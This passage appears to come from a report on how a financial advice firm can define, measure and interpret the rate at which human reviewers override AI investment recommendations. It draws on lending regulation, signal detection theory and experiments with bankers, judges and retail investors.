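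Investment advice has no such cut-off. The lending terms also fit badly because they depend on whether an override favours the applicant. Asurity's *Five Ways to Manage Exceptions and Overrides for Risk Mitigation* (2023) explains that a low-side override treats the applicant more favourably than the algorithm would. Whether a riskier or safer portfolio favours an investment client depends partly on whether they need the money soon or have 30 years to invest. An advice firm should therefore record whether an override raised or lowered the client's risk.

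Suppose 55 of the 90 material changes lower the client's risk, 15 raise it and 20 leave it the same, for example by delaying an investment. The 60 rejections should be reported separately unless the reviewer has already chosen a replacement. Reviewers can't lower the risk for a client at level 1 or raise it for a client at level 5, so the rate of lowering should exclude level 1 cases and the rate of raising should exclude level 5 cases. If the reviewed cases have the same mix of risk levels as a normal month, 1,700 are at levels 2 to 5 and 1,800 are at levels 1 to 4. Reviewers then lowered the risk in 3.2% of the cases where they could have (55 of 1,700) and raised it in 0.8% (15 of 1,800).

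If those figures were reversed, with 55 changes raising risk and 15 lowering it, the total override rate would still be 7.5%. The head of compliance might then want to ask whether someone was pressing reviewers to sell riskier funds.

These formulas are lending conventions, and US bank regulators have not extended them to newer AI. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) sets no formula for override rates and excludes generative and agentic AI. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the same guidance and withdrew a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring. It also says the regulators plan to ask for comments on how banks use AI. For now, an advice firm will have to write its own definition of the intervention rate.

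### How much of a change could be chance

The firm counted every reviewed case, so 7.5% is exact for that month. As an estimate of how often the same reviewers would override similar recommendations over a longer period, it is less certain. The simplest calculation of a 95% confidence interval takes two steps:

- Standard error = √(0.075 × 0.925 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0059, or 0.59 percentage points
- Interval = 7.5% ± 1.96 × 0.59 points, or about 6.3% to 8.7%

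The Wilson method is more reliable for small groups and for rates near zero. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of cases and z = 1.96, its limits are:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 150 overrides in 2,000 reviews, this gives a range of 6.4% to 8.7%. When the firm compares two months of this size, both rates are uncertain, so a difference of up to about 1.6 percentage points could easily be chance. A fall from 7.5% to 6.5% therefore doesn't need explaining, but a steady fall over six months would.

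An observed rate of zero is uncertain too. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no overrides in 300 reviews would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so this result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of reviews gives nearly the same upper limit and is easier to remember.

The estimate for the unreviewed recommendations is much less precise than the monthly rate. Eight overrides in 400 random cases give an interval of 1.0% to 3.9%, so reviewers might have overridden about 80 to 310 of the other 8,000 if they had reviewed them.

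These calculations assume that overrides are independent of each other. If a single wrong price causes 40 overrides in one afternoon, the true uncertainty is larger than the interval indicates. The interval also doesn't account for overrides missing from the log.

### Comparing reviewers, products, clients and versions

Banks typically track overrides by reason, sales channel, score band and the analyst who approved the credit, according to the OCC. An advice firm would want to compare overrides by reviewer, product, client group and model version.

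Suppose the four reviewers each check 500 cases and make 20, 35, 40 and 55 overrides. Their rates range from 4% to 11%. The interval for the lowest rate is 2.6% to 6.1% and for the highest 8.5% to 14.0%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The fourth reviewer may still be no stricter than the others if that person handles all the pension transfers. Comparing only cases from the random sample would be fairer, provided the software also assigns those cases to reviewers at random. However, each reviewer sees only about 100 of them a month.

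A change in the mix of products can also change the overall override rate. Suppose reviewers override 17.5% of 400 complex recommendations and 5% of 1,600 simple ones, for a total of 70 + 80 = 150 overrides. The following month there are 200 complex recommendations and 1,800 simple ones. Reviewers override each type at the same rate as before, making 35 + 90 = 125 overrides, but the overall rate drops from 7.5% to 6.25%. If the firm had updated its model between the two months, it could easily mistake this drop for an improvement in the model.

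New versions can also change how people behave. The FDIC's *Risk Management Examination Manual for Credit Card Activities* (2007) notes that override rates may rise after a bank introduces a new scoring system, until staff gain confidence in it. The firm should record the date of each update and avoid judging a version on its first few weeks.

Comparing overrides across client groups can reveal unfair treatment. In lending, the OCC warns that excessive overrides may indicate illegal discrimination. An advice firm could check whether reviewers lower the risk level more often for women than for men with similar finances and goals. To do this, it needs to record the direction of each override, because the two groups could have the same total override rate even if the directions differed.

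In a small group, a single override can change the rate substantially. If reviewers override two of 20 recommendations for clients over 85, the rate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 30.1%. One more override would raise the rate to 15%. Combining six months of data might give 12 overrides in 120 cases, which is also 10% but with a narrower interval of 5.8% to 16.7%. For groups of fewer than 100 cases, the firm could report counts without percentages.

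Comparing many groups also creates false alarms. If the firm compares 40 groups with no real differences between them, about two will look unusual at the 95% level. When a result is surprising, someone should read the files and check whether the pattern continues the next month.

### A definition a firm could adopt

The invented firm could put the following definition in its compliance manual:

The override rate for a month is the number of cases in which a reviewer rejected or materially changed the system's original recommendation, divided by the number of cases that reviewers decided. It covers recommendations that the system produced in that month.

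The firm would need some rules to apply it consistently:

- A case is one decision about one client's investments, however many drafts the system writes. The original recommendation is the first complete one.
- A change is material if it alters the risk level, swaps a product for one with different risks, charges or withdrawal terms, changes the amount by 5% or more, or delays the investment by more than 30 days.
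- Changing the client's data counts as an override if it leads to materially different advice, unless the client sent the correction unprompted.
- An escalated case counts once, according to the final decision. Open cases stay out of the rate until someone decides them, and the firm then updates the figure for the original month.
- Wording edits, escalations that end in approval, client refusals and suspensions each have their own count. The entry for a suspension includes its length and the number of clients affected.
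- The firm calculates separate rates for triggered and random cases, with the number of cases and a 95% interval. It also counts how many overrides raised the client's risk and how many lowered it.
- If the firm changes any of these rules, it uses the log to recalculate the previous 12 months.

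## Why the same intervention rate can mean good or failed oversight

The invented firm's reviewers made 150 overrides in 2,000 reviews, a rate of 7.5%. A careful team could produce that rate, but so could a timid one, or one that overrides files at random. The rate depends on both how much of the advice is unsuitable and what the reviewers do, and the log records only the total.

### What goes into the rate

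Suppose a panel of experts had enough time to read all 2,000 reviewed files and could identify the unsuitable recommendations. Let p be the share of recommendations that are unsuitable. The detection rate, h (for "hit"), is the share of unsuitable recommendations that reviewers override. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of suitable recommendations that they override.

Unsuitable recommendations make up p of the total, and reviewers override h of them, which contributes p × h to the override rate. Suitable recommendations make up the remaining 1 − p, and reviewers override f of them. Adding the two gives:

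override rate = p × h + (1 − p) × f

If 5% of recommendations are unsuitable, and reviewers override 90% of those and 3.16% of the suitable ones, the intervention rate is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.0316, or about 7.5%.

The firm sees only its intervention rate, which depends on three unknowns: the share of recommendations that are unsuitable (p), the share of unsuitable recommendations it overrides (the detection rate), and the share of suitable recommendations it overrides. It can't work out all three from one number, and even knowing p wouldn't be enough to find the detection rate. If the firm knew that exactly 100 of the 2,000 recommendations were unsuitable, its 150 overrides could include all 100 or none of them, so the detection rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

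The equation does imply that reviewers can't catch more unsuitable recommendations than they override in total. If 400 recommendations are unsuitable and reviewers override 150, at least 250 get through.

### Three cases with 150 overrides

Each case below has 2,000 reviews and a 7.5% override rate. Override precision is the share of overrides in which the original recommendation was in fact unsuitable.

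| | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable recommendations | 100 | 400 | 200 |
| Caught | 90 | 120 | 15 |
| Missed | 10 | 280 | 185 |
| False alarms | 60 | 30 | 135 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 30% | 7.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 3.2% | 1.9% | 7.5% |
| Override precision | 60% | 80% | 10% |

Reviewers in Case A do their job well. Of the 1,850 recommendations they approve, only 10 are unsuitable. They also change or delay good advice for 60 clients, but this drawback is probably acceptable.

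Case B has the highest precision but also the most missed cases. A manager who checked only the overrides would find that four in five were right and might well praise the team, even though 280 clients received unsuitable advice that a reviewer had approved. Precision is high partly because so much of the advice is bad. Someone who overrode files at random would be right 20% of the time in Case B and 5% of the time in Case A.

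In Case C, the reviewers do no better than if they chose files at random. They override 7.5% of the unsuitable recommendations and 7.5% of the suitable ones, so a tenth of the approved advice is unsuitable, the same share as before the review.

The log would show 1,850 approvals in all three cases. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which is about safety-critical design work, warns that a record of human acceptance does not by itself prove that the work is correct.

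### When the rate falls

Suppose the firm starts in Case A, and a few months later its override rate has dropped to 4.9% (98 overrides in 2,000 reviews). The drop is too large to be due to chance. The reviewers may have stopped paying attention, but a firm that has just paid for a new model will be inclined to credit the model.

| | Before | Better model | Failing reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable recommendations | 100 | 40 | 100 |
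| Detection rate | 90% | 90% | 38% |
| Caught | 90 | 36 | 38 |
| False alarms | 60 | 62 | 60 |
| Total overrides | 150 | 98 | 98 |
| Missed | 10 | 4 | 62 |
| Override precision | 60% | 37% | 39% |

Checking the overrides would hardly help distinguish a better model from failing reviewers, because precision falls to almost the same level in both cases. The difference is in the approved recommendations, of which 4 are unsuitable with the better model and 62 if reviewers are failing.

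Errors can also be rare and often missed at the same time, because people get worse at finding things that seldom appear. In the experiments reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer, and raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment where 10% of items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them. Combining several people's judgements reduced misses in most conditions but not in that one, presumably because most of those people were wrong.

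At the invented firm, a better model could therefore make the final advice worse. Suppose unsuitable recommendations fall from 100 to 40, but reviewers grow used to finding nothing wrong and catch only 60% of them. They would then miss 16, up from 10 before the improvement. If their false-alarm rate also fell to 2%, the override rate would be about 3.2%, which looks even better than 4.9%.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the general problem, known as the irony of automation. The more capable a system is, the harder it is for a person to intervene reliably, especially in the rare cases where intervention matters most.

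### Telling good advice from bad, and being ready to object

A reviewer can let unsuitable advice through because nothing in the file looks wrong, or because something looks wrong but not wrong enough to justify intervening. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals in noise, separates these two problems.

In this theory, each file gives the reviewer some evidence that the advice is unsuitable. Unsuitable recommendations produce more evidence on average than suitable ones, but the two groups overlap. The house buyer's file might contain one worrying sentence, while the file for a suitable recommendation to a client with odd spending habits might contain three. The reviewer objects when the evidence passes a personal threshold. Gaube and colleagues describe AI monitoring in these terms and note that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions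 affect how people interpret what they see.

The theory has a measure for each part:

- Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average evidence in unsuitable and suitable cases, measured in units of their spread. A reviewer who cannot tell the two apart has a sensitivity of zero.
- The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive value means that the reviewer is reluctant to object, and a negative value means that the reviewer objects readily.

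*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to decisions by language models about when to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −½ × (z(h) + z(f))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(7.5%) is −1.44. Case A's sensitivity is therefore 1.28 − (−1.86), or about 3.1.

| | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
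|---|---|---|
| Case A | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Case B | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Case C | 0 | 1.4 |

The reviewers in Cases B and C are about equally reluctant to object, but they need different help. Case B's reviewers can partly tell good advice from bad but object too rarely. With the same sensitivity but Case A's willingness to object, they would catch about 275 unsuitable recommendations instead of 120. False alarms would rise from 30 to about 230, and the override rate would reach 25%. A firm could check whether these reviewers fear blame for rejecting recommendations, or whether rejecting one takes much longer than approving it.

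Encouraging Case C's reviewers to object more would be nearly useless. If they doubled their overrides to 300, they would catch 30 unsuitable recommendations but also override 270 suitable ones. The reviewers need better information or training, or perhaps they should be replaced.

The way a firm presents a recommendation can change how many errors reviewers catch or how many false alarms they raise. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* cites research by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether or not the recommendations were correct. Reviewers who responded this way would raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes two possible effects of showing a longer record of the work to an AI model that oversees other AI systems. A convincing record might make errors harder to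 spot, or the extra steps might give the model more to doubt and lead it to reject more correct work. If a firm's human reviewers reacted in both ways, they could catch 20 fewer unsuitable recommendations and raise 20 more false alarms, and the override rate would stay the same.

Researchers can miss such shifts too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that studies of AI-assisted decisions often measure accuracy and agreement with the AI, which don't show whether a design has changed people's thresholds. It reports that when a tool helped people examine hypotheses instead of recommending an answer, they kept roughly the same threshold as without AI. This is another reason for a firm to try having reviewers form their own judgement first, although that design differs from the hypothesis tool.

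A log of the changes people make can leave out most of what they notice, as an experiment with teaching experts shows. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, a sensitivity of about 1.1. They caught larger errors more often, 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But they revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. Based on revisions alone, their sensitivity would be only about 0.15, close to Case C. Keeping your own rating is often the correct response to a bad one from the AI, so the experts weren't necessarily failing.

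The formulas for d′ and c assume that the evidence varies equally among suitable and unsuitable recommendations, which may not be true of investment advice. In Case B, the 120 errors that reviewers caught might have been glaring, such as a high-risk fund for someone with no savings, while nothing in the files revealed the other 280. Encouraging reviewers to object more would then produce many more false alarms and catch hardly any more errors. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses a measure of sensitivity that doesn't rely on the normal curve, but that wouldn't help reviewers who never receive the necessary information. The firm would have to read some of the 280 files to find out why reviewers missed the errors.

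### Whether any range is "healthy"

A firm can't reliably judge its override rate against a standard range, because some published ranges contradict each other. MIF Explorer's *User Override Rate*, an entry in an online library of product metrics, calls 20% to 40% healthy for AI outputs and recommends investigating rates below 10% in case users aren't reviewing at all. Compliance Action's *Question & Answer* (1999), written for lenders that use credit scores, suggests auditing when overrides reach 5% or even less. The invented firm's 7.5% would therefore raise concern under both standards, as too low for the first and too high for the second.

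The two standards have different purposes. Compliance Action was answering a question about a rumoured 10% guideline, above which US bank examiners would supposedly look for discrimination. It confirmed that this was "the word on the street" but warned that the guideline did not appear in the written examination procedures. It also argued that a lender with more than 10% overrides isn't really following its scoring system. MIF Explorer's standard is about the quality of AI outputs, and counts any change a user makes after accepting an output, including changes of style. Neither source offers data showing that organisations inside its range make better decisions.

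In a hypothetical example from MIF Explorer, users override 12% of a content generator's outputs, and an audit finds factual errors in 35% of the outputs they left unedited. About 31% of all outputs therefore contain errors that nobody corrected. Even if every override fixed a real error, users would have caught only 28% of the errors. Yet a 12% override rate is too high to trigger an investigation under MIF Explorer's own thresholds.

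Rates also vary widely between fields. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of alerts from drug-safety systems. The number and quality of the alerts influence these rates, and clinicians who receive too many poor alerts may also dismiss important ones. The paper nevertheless uses override rates as a rough guide to the share of false alerts when it compares its system with others. This would be right only if clinicians overrode nearly all the false alerts and hardly any of the real ones.

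The deeper problem with a fixed range is that the override rate can change greatly with the quality of the advice, even when the reviewers perform the same. If Case A's reviewers kept their detection and false-alarm rates, they would override 4.0% of recommendations when 1% were unsuitable and 20.5% when 20% were. If the system made no mistakes, they would still override 3.2%, and every override would be wrong.

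The choice of model can change the override rate even when every human decision stays the same. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) compared caseworkers' placements of homeless people with the predictions of several models and counted each disagreement as an override. The overall rate was 18.8% with one model and 23.4% with another, and the higher rate did not reflect more careful review.

The FDIC tells bank examiners that both high and extremely low volumes of exceptions to lending policy may need follow-up, but gives no numbers. In its chapter on credit scoring, the FDIC says that a high volume of overrides is equivalent to having no cut-off score and makes it hard to judge whether the scoring system works.

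Setting limits in advance still has some value, because limits are easy to monitor and make it harder for a manager to explain away an uncomfortable figure later. A firm can calculate a range from the formula. Suppose independent checks suggest that between 4% and 6% of reviewed recommendations are unsuitable, and the firm wants reviewers to catch at least 80% of those while overriding no more than 4% of suitable ones. The lowest intervention rate consistent with this is 0.04 × 0.80, or 3.2%, if reviewers override no suitable recommendations. The highest is 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.04, or about 9.8%.

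Apart from chance variation, a rate outside this range would mean that the firm's assumptions about the advice or the reviewers were wrong. A rate inside it would prove very little, because reviewers could also get there by overriding 7.5% of files at random, or by knowing the limits and aiming for the middle.

### What the rate can reasonably prompt

A near-zero override rate is a reason to measure how often the system is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on using AI to build and test software, recommends comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a non-zero error rate is not reviewing. Suppose the invented firm's reviewers overrode only 10 of 2,000 recommendations. If an independent check found that about 100 of the 2,000 (5%) were unsuitable, the reviewers must have missed at least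 90. If it found only about eight (0.4%), 10 overrides could be an excellent result.

The paper's rule is too strict for small samples. If one recommendation in 1,000 is unsuitable, a reviewer who checks 500 a month has about a 61% chance of seeing no unsuitable ones in a given month. Over a year, the same reviewer would see about six, so a year without an override would be much harder to defend.

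Reviewers may also find nothing to object to because the firm's standards are vague. The FDIC warns that an absence of exceptions can mean a lending policy is too general to set clear limits. An advice firm that defined "balanced" as anything from 20% to 80% in shares would have the same problem, because almost any portfolio would comply.

A near-zero intervention rate can also raise the question of whether a UK firm's reviews count as human involvement under data protection law. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says in *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems?* that reviewers who can use only the same data as the AI system may not be reviewing meaningfully. The guidance is changing, and Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* gives 29 May 2026 as the closing date for comments on a new draft.

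A sudden change in the rate is usually more informative than its level, because most of what affects the rate stays the same from one day to the next. Reviewers at the invented firm check about 100 cases a day and normally override seven or eight. If they override 15 on the day after a model update, the firm should look at the update first. One such day could be chance, but two in a row almost certainly wouldn't be. The ICO suggests temporarily increasing human scrutiny when results move outside target levels, which a firm can do before it knows the cause. The firm should also check for ordinary explanations, such as a new trigger that sends riskier cases to reviewers or a change in what counts as material.

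Large differences between reviewers' override rates can also be useful evidence if the software assigns cases at random. Each reviewer then receives about the same share of unsuitable recommendations, so any difference beyond chance must come from their detection or false-alarm rates. Suppose two reviewers each check 500 cases, including 25 unsuitable ones, and the first makes 20 overrides while the second makes 55. The first must have missed at least five unsuitable recommendations, and the second must have raised at least 30 false alarms. Either could still be better at detecting unsuitable recommendations, because the second might have caught all 25 or only a few.

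The first reviewer may be less strict than the second, but the two may also differ in skill, so asking both to move towards the average may not improve their decisions. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) studied radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*. They note that standard methods attribute differences in diagnosis rates entirely to preferences, such as how willing a doctor is to risk a false alarm. Their method also allows for differences in skill, and they found evidence that skill accounted for a large part of the wide variation in diagnosis rates. Telling a less skilled reviewer to override more often would change the reviewer's rate without improving their judgement.

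The firm should therefore have someone else reread a sample of both reviewers' files, including approvals, without seeing the original decisions. In *Human review*, part of its audit guidance, the ICO expects organisations to have a process for re-reviewing or overturning decisions, for example if there is one "rogue" reviewer. Any firm needs independent judgements of both overridden and approved recommendations to tell which of the three cases it is in. It can also plant known errors to see how reviewers handle them.

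### When review prevents errors before they happen

Reviewers can also improve advice without overriding it. Suppose a product manager at the invented firm wants cautious clients' portfolios to include a fund that restricts withdrawals, but drops the idea because the reviewers would block it. The reviewers have protected perhaps hundreds of clients, and the log doesn't show it. If the firm abolished review because of its low override rate, the product manager might bring the idea back.

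The override rate can also fall because the firm fixes problems that reviewers find. If 50 of the month's 150 overrides involve house buyers, and the firm adds a question about planned purchases, those overrides should mostly disappear and the rate would fall from 7.5% to about 5%. House buyers among the 8,000 clients whose recommendations nobody reviews would also benefit, although the rate doesn't count them.

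*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) similarly argues that as a medical AI model learns from clinicians' overrides and improves, clinicians will override it less on the decisions it handles well, and the remaining overrides will concentrate on its blind spots. Each override would then be more useful for improving the model. The argument rests on a simplified example of a 500-patient practice and doesn't show that override rates have fallen for this reason.

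A firm with inattentive reviewers could also use deterrence as an excuse for any low intervention rate. A firm that makes this argument should be able to name the product changes it dropped, or the questions it rewrote, because of its reviewers. It should also be able to show that fewer of the system's original recommendations are now unsuitable.

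## How often people override investment advice, and whether they are right

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at a large German savings bank that compared professionals' judgement with an AI's investment advice, then tested how customers responded. Bankers could change the AI's advice before passing it on, and customers could accept or ignore what they received, but only the bankers' changes resemble overrides.

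### Bankers and an AI assess the same loans

The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. In the experiment, an investor earned interest if the borrower repaid and lost the whole stake if the borrower defaulted. The researchers trained a neural network on more than a million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts, including the borrower's income, occupation and interest rate. It correctly predicted the outcome of 73% of the loans they had held back for testing.

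Twenty-seven experienced bankers each assessed ten loans from a pool of 24 in September 2021, making 270 assessments in total. They saw the same seven facts as the AI, gave each loan one of seven risk levels, and recommended whether to invest. The bankers then saw the AI's risk level and answered again. To encourage care, the researchers picked one initial and one final recommendation per banker at random and paid €10 for each that was correct.

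The bankers' initial recommendations matched the AI's 58.5% of the time, and their final ones 70%. The average gap between their risk levels and the AI's shrank from 1.4 levels to 0.9. The AI clearly influenced the bankers, but they still disagreed with it on about 80 of the 270 final recommendations.

### Why 30% disagreement is not an override rate

The bankers objected four times as often as the invented firm's reviewers, who override 7.5% of the recommendations they check, but the two rates measure different things. The researchers showed the bankers only the AI's risk level, with no recommendation to override, so that they would think about it critically instead of accepting a yes or no.

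A banker could agree with the AI's risk level and still reach the opposite recommendation. In a three-year loan at 10% interest, €100 grows to €133 if the borrower repays, so investing beats keeping the money only if the chance of default is below about 25%. The AI's "low risk" level covers chances from 20% to just under 40%. The AI would recommend investing if it put the chance at 22% but not at 35%, and the banker would see "low risk" in both cases.

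The bonus may have caused further disagreement. It rewarded bankers for predicting whether a loan would default, while the AI compared the loan's expected payoff with that of not investing. At a 35% chance of default, a banker hoping for the bonus should recommend the loan because it will probably be repaid, even though the customer should expect to get back only about €87 of each €100.

The order of the task also matters. Bankers had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's view. Reviewers who start from a finished recommendation might disagree less often, even with the same skill and files.

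### Whether the bankers were right

The bankers' final recommendations were about three percentage points less accurate than the AI's, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). With only 27 bankers, this result does not show that the two were equally good, since it is compatible with the bankers being roughly eight points worse or two points better.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how often the bankers were right when they disagreed. Each recommendation was yes or no, and each loan either defaulted or did not, so exactly one side was right in every disagreement. Three percentage points of 270 is about eight recommendations. If the bankers disagreed 80 times and ended up eight correct answers behind, they were right about 36 times and wrong about 44 times:

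- Right + wrong = 80
- Right − wrong = −8
- Right = 36, or 45% of disagreements

The bankers were right in 45% of their disagreements with the AI, so they seem to have had some ability to spot its mistakes. If the AI was right about 70% of the time, someone who contradicted it at random would have been right only about 30% of the time. But to improve the advice overall, the bankers would have had to be right in more than half of their disagreements.

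A smaller comparison had a similar result. For the customer stage, the researchers took ten of the loans and used the bankers' most common final recommendation for each. These recommendations differed from the AI's on two loans. The bankers corrected the AI's mistake on one and replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one on the other. The AI's recommendations and the bankers' were each right on seven of the ten loans.

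The bankers had no information that the AI lacked, so this was a hard test for them. In the house buyer's case, the reviewer can read a comment that the scoring formula ignores. An override based on that comment is more likely to be right than one based on a different reading of the same seven facts. The experiment is therefore a poor guide to how well reviewers can do with the full client file, though it gives reason to doubt overrides by reviewers who see only what the system saw.

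### Evidence from bail and hiring

Researchers have studied overrides for longer in other fields. The work on bail and hiring below concerns scoring systems that predate today's language models, but it still provides evidence about what people do with the power to overrule a prediction.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined US judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better. They appeared more likely to use relevant information the algorithm lacked, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

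*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that had introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. It found that managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with worse hires on average. Some of these managers may have known things about applicants that the test missed, but any such knowledge did not make up for their mistakes.

People can also defer too much. Yang and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened CVs less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much. In other work they review, people adjusted their decisions too far towards an AI's predictions, especially when the predictions came with explanations. But doctors, judges and supply chain workers often gave an AI's advice too little weight. Automation bias and unwarranted overriding can therefore both occur in the same profession,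 so a firm cannot assume that its reviewers are prone to only one of them.

### What carries over to investment advice

The bail results suggest that a firm should not judge all its reviewers by their average. Suppose one of the invented firm's four reviewers makes good overrides and the other three do not. Telling all four to override less would reduce the harm from the three but waste the skill of the fourth. The firm would probably do better to find out what the good reviewer looks at and show it to the others.

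The override rates do not carry over to investment advice, because they depend on how often the system is wrong and on what counts as disagreement. The method of deciding who was right does not carry over either, because whether a borrower defaults shows who was right about a loan, but an investment's return does not show who was right about the advice.

The point at which an override does more good than harm also differs. In the bankers' task, a wrong "yes" and a wrong "no" cost them the same bonus, so they had to be right more than half the time. In investment advice, stopping a suitable recommendation may only cause a short delay. Suppose that costs a client £50 on average, while letting an unsuitable recommendation through costs £400. If q is the share of overrides that are correct, overriding is worthwhile when:

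q × £400 > (1 − q) × £50

This is true when q is above about 11%. The reviewers in Case A, where 60% of overrides were correct, would be well above that threshold. The random overrides in Case C, where 10% were correct, would come close to breaking even but leave most of the bad advice in place. The calculation covers only the harm to clients, and a firm would also have to count the reviewers' time. If an override replaces good advice with something unsuitable, a false alarm costs much more than £50.

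Reviewers who override a language model's advice may substitute their own preferences for the client's. In a survey experiment, Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025) compared the portfolios that professional advisers and language models recommended for described clients. The advisers strongly projected their own portfolios onto their clients, though older and more experienced advisers did so less. An adviser who likes shares might therefore override a cautious recommendation and believe that the new portfolio suits the client better. The firm could detect this by counting the overrides that raise risk and those that lower it.

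### Clients follow advice more when a banker is involved

In the second stage of the German experiment, researchers approached customers in two of the bank's branches in October and November 2021. The final analysis covers 130 people. They received €100 for each of the ten loans and decided whether to invest it, first without advice and then with advice. At least one participant in ten would receive the real outcome of one decision, so customers had a reason to take the task seriously.

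The researchers assigned people to groups at random. They told one group that the advice came from an AI. Two other groups received the bankers' version. The researchers told one of these that a banker had worked with an AI, and told the other only about the banker.

On the four loans where the AI and the bankers gave identical advice and risk levels, customers followed the advice 79.2% of the time if they knew that a banker had worked with the AI, and 68.3% of the time if they thought it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences in the advice and the customers, the banker's involvement raised the rate at which customers followed the advice by 15.5 percentage points. The increase was 21.3 points for riskier loans and a statistically insignificant 9.4 points for safer ones.

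Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as closely as those who heard about both the banker and the machine. This suggests that they responded to the banker rather than to the combination of the two.

However, the descriptions of the adviser differed slightly. Customers in both banker groups read that the banker's pay gave no reason to mislead them, but the AI group read nothing similar. The researchers therefore ran an online experiment in 2024 with 87 usable participants, identical advice and more closely matched descriptions. The increase was smaller, at about seven points.

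The online experiment also examined why people followed the advice. Beforehand, participants expected a banker using an AI to be right about 76% of the time, compared with 69% for an AI alone, but these expectations did not explain who followed the advice. Emotional trust, meaning how comfortable people felt relying on the adviser, explained more of the difference, but only among people who had been unsure of their own decisions. This part of the evidence is weaker because the sample was small, the researchers dropped some survey questions with unreliable answers, and following the advice may itself have led people to report feeling comfortable.

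Customers who knew the banker was involved also ended up with better payoffs. Yang and colleagues put the increase at about 45%, but they calculated it on a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to avoiding a total loss, so it does not mean that customers earned 45% more euros on average. The benefit also depended on the advice being reasonably good.

The same effect does harm when the advice is bad. In Case B, reviewers at the invented firm approve 280 unsuitable recommendations. If clients behaved like the bank's customers, about 191 would follow the advice when they thought it came from an AI, and about 222 when they knew a person had been involved. The firm's review would lead 31 more people to make an unsuitable investment. A firm that advertises human review should therefore be confident that the review works.

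### How far people resist unsound advice

The Ontario Securities Commission tested whether people resist bad advice better when it comes from one source than from another. Its experiment had 7,771 participants, of whom 4,834 were included in the main analysis. Some suggestions were sound, meaning they followed accepted principles for the participant's risk profile, and others were unsound, meaning they clearly broke those principles. After the researchers corrected the cash suggestion that had distorted the first round, participants followed sound suggestions much more closely than unsound ones.

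They still did not reject the unsound suggestions completely. The table shows how much participants put in equities, with the suggested share in brackets.

| Risk profile | No suggestion | Sound suggestion | Unsound suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 35% | 28% (20%) | 45% (75%) |
| Balanced | 41% | 47% (60%) | 35% (20%) |
| Growth | 57% | 63% (80%) | 50% (15%) |

Conservative investors are the closest match to the house buyer. They put 35% in equities without a suggestion and 45% when an adviser suggested 75%, so they moved a quarter of the way towards advice that was plainly wrong for them. On a $20,000 investment, that is an extra $2,000 in equities.

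People showed no clear difference in how well they rejected unsound suggestions from an AI, a human, or a human using AI. They reported slightly less trust in the unsound suggestions that involved AI, but deviated from them to a similar degree regardless of source. A firm that surveys its clients about trust would therefore learn little about whether they can protect themselves from unsound advice.

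The Ontario experiment gives only weak support to the German finding that human involvement makes people follow advice more closely. The difference between human advice and human advice with AI had a p-value of 0.037, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but above the stricter 0.0125 the researchers had set because they were making four comparisons. The difference between AI alone and a human with AI, the comparison closest to the German one, was not significant either.

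The settings may explain part of the gap. In Ontario, people invested imaginary money on the advice of an invented firm, while the German customers were in their own bank's branch and could win real money. The Ontario researchers expected people to follow a human adviser more closely in real life, where they would have a relationship with that person.

### When savers can ignore the software

In August 2017, a large asset manager gave French employees a similar choice over their own savings when it added a robo-adviser to the workplace saving plans it runs. The software proposes a portfolio and emails the saver if the holdings later drift too far from the target. It then suggests trades to restore the balance, but they go ahead only if the saver agrees.

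Bianchi and Brière (2024), in *Human-Robot Interactions in Investment Decisions*, followed these accounts until June 2021. Savers rebalanced after about 44% of alerts. The share dropped to 22.5% during the sharp market falls of late 2018 and early 2020, compared with 48% at other times. When savers did rebalance, they followed the software's proposal about 85% of the time.

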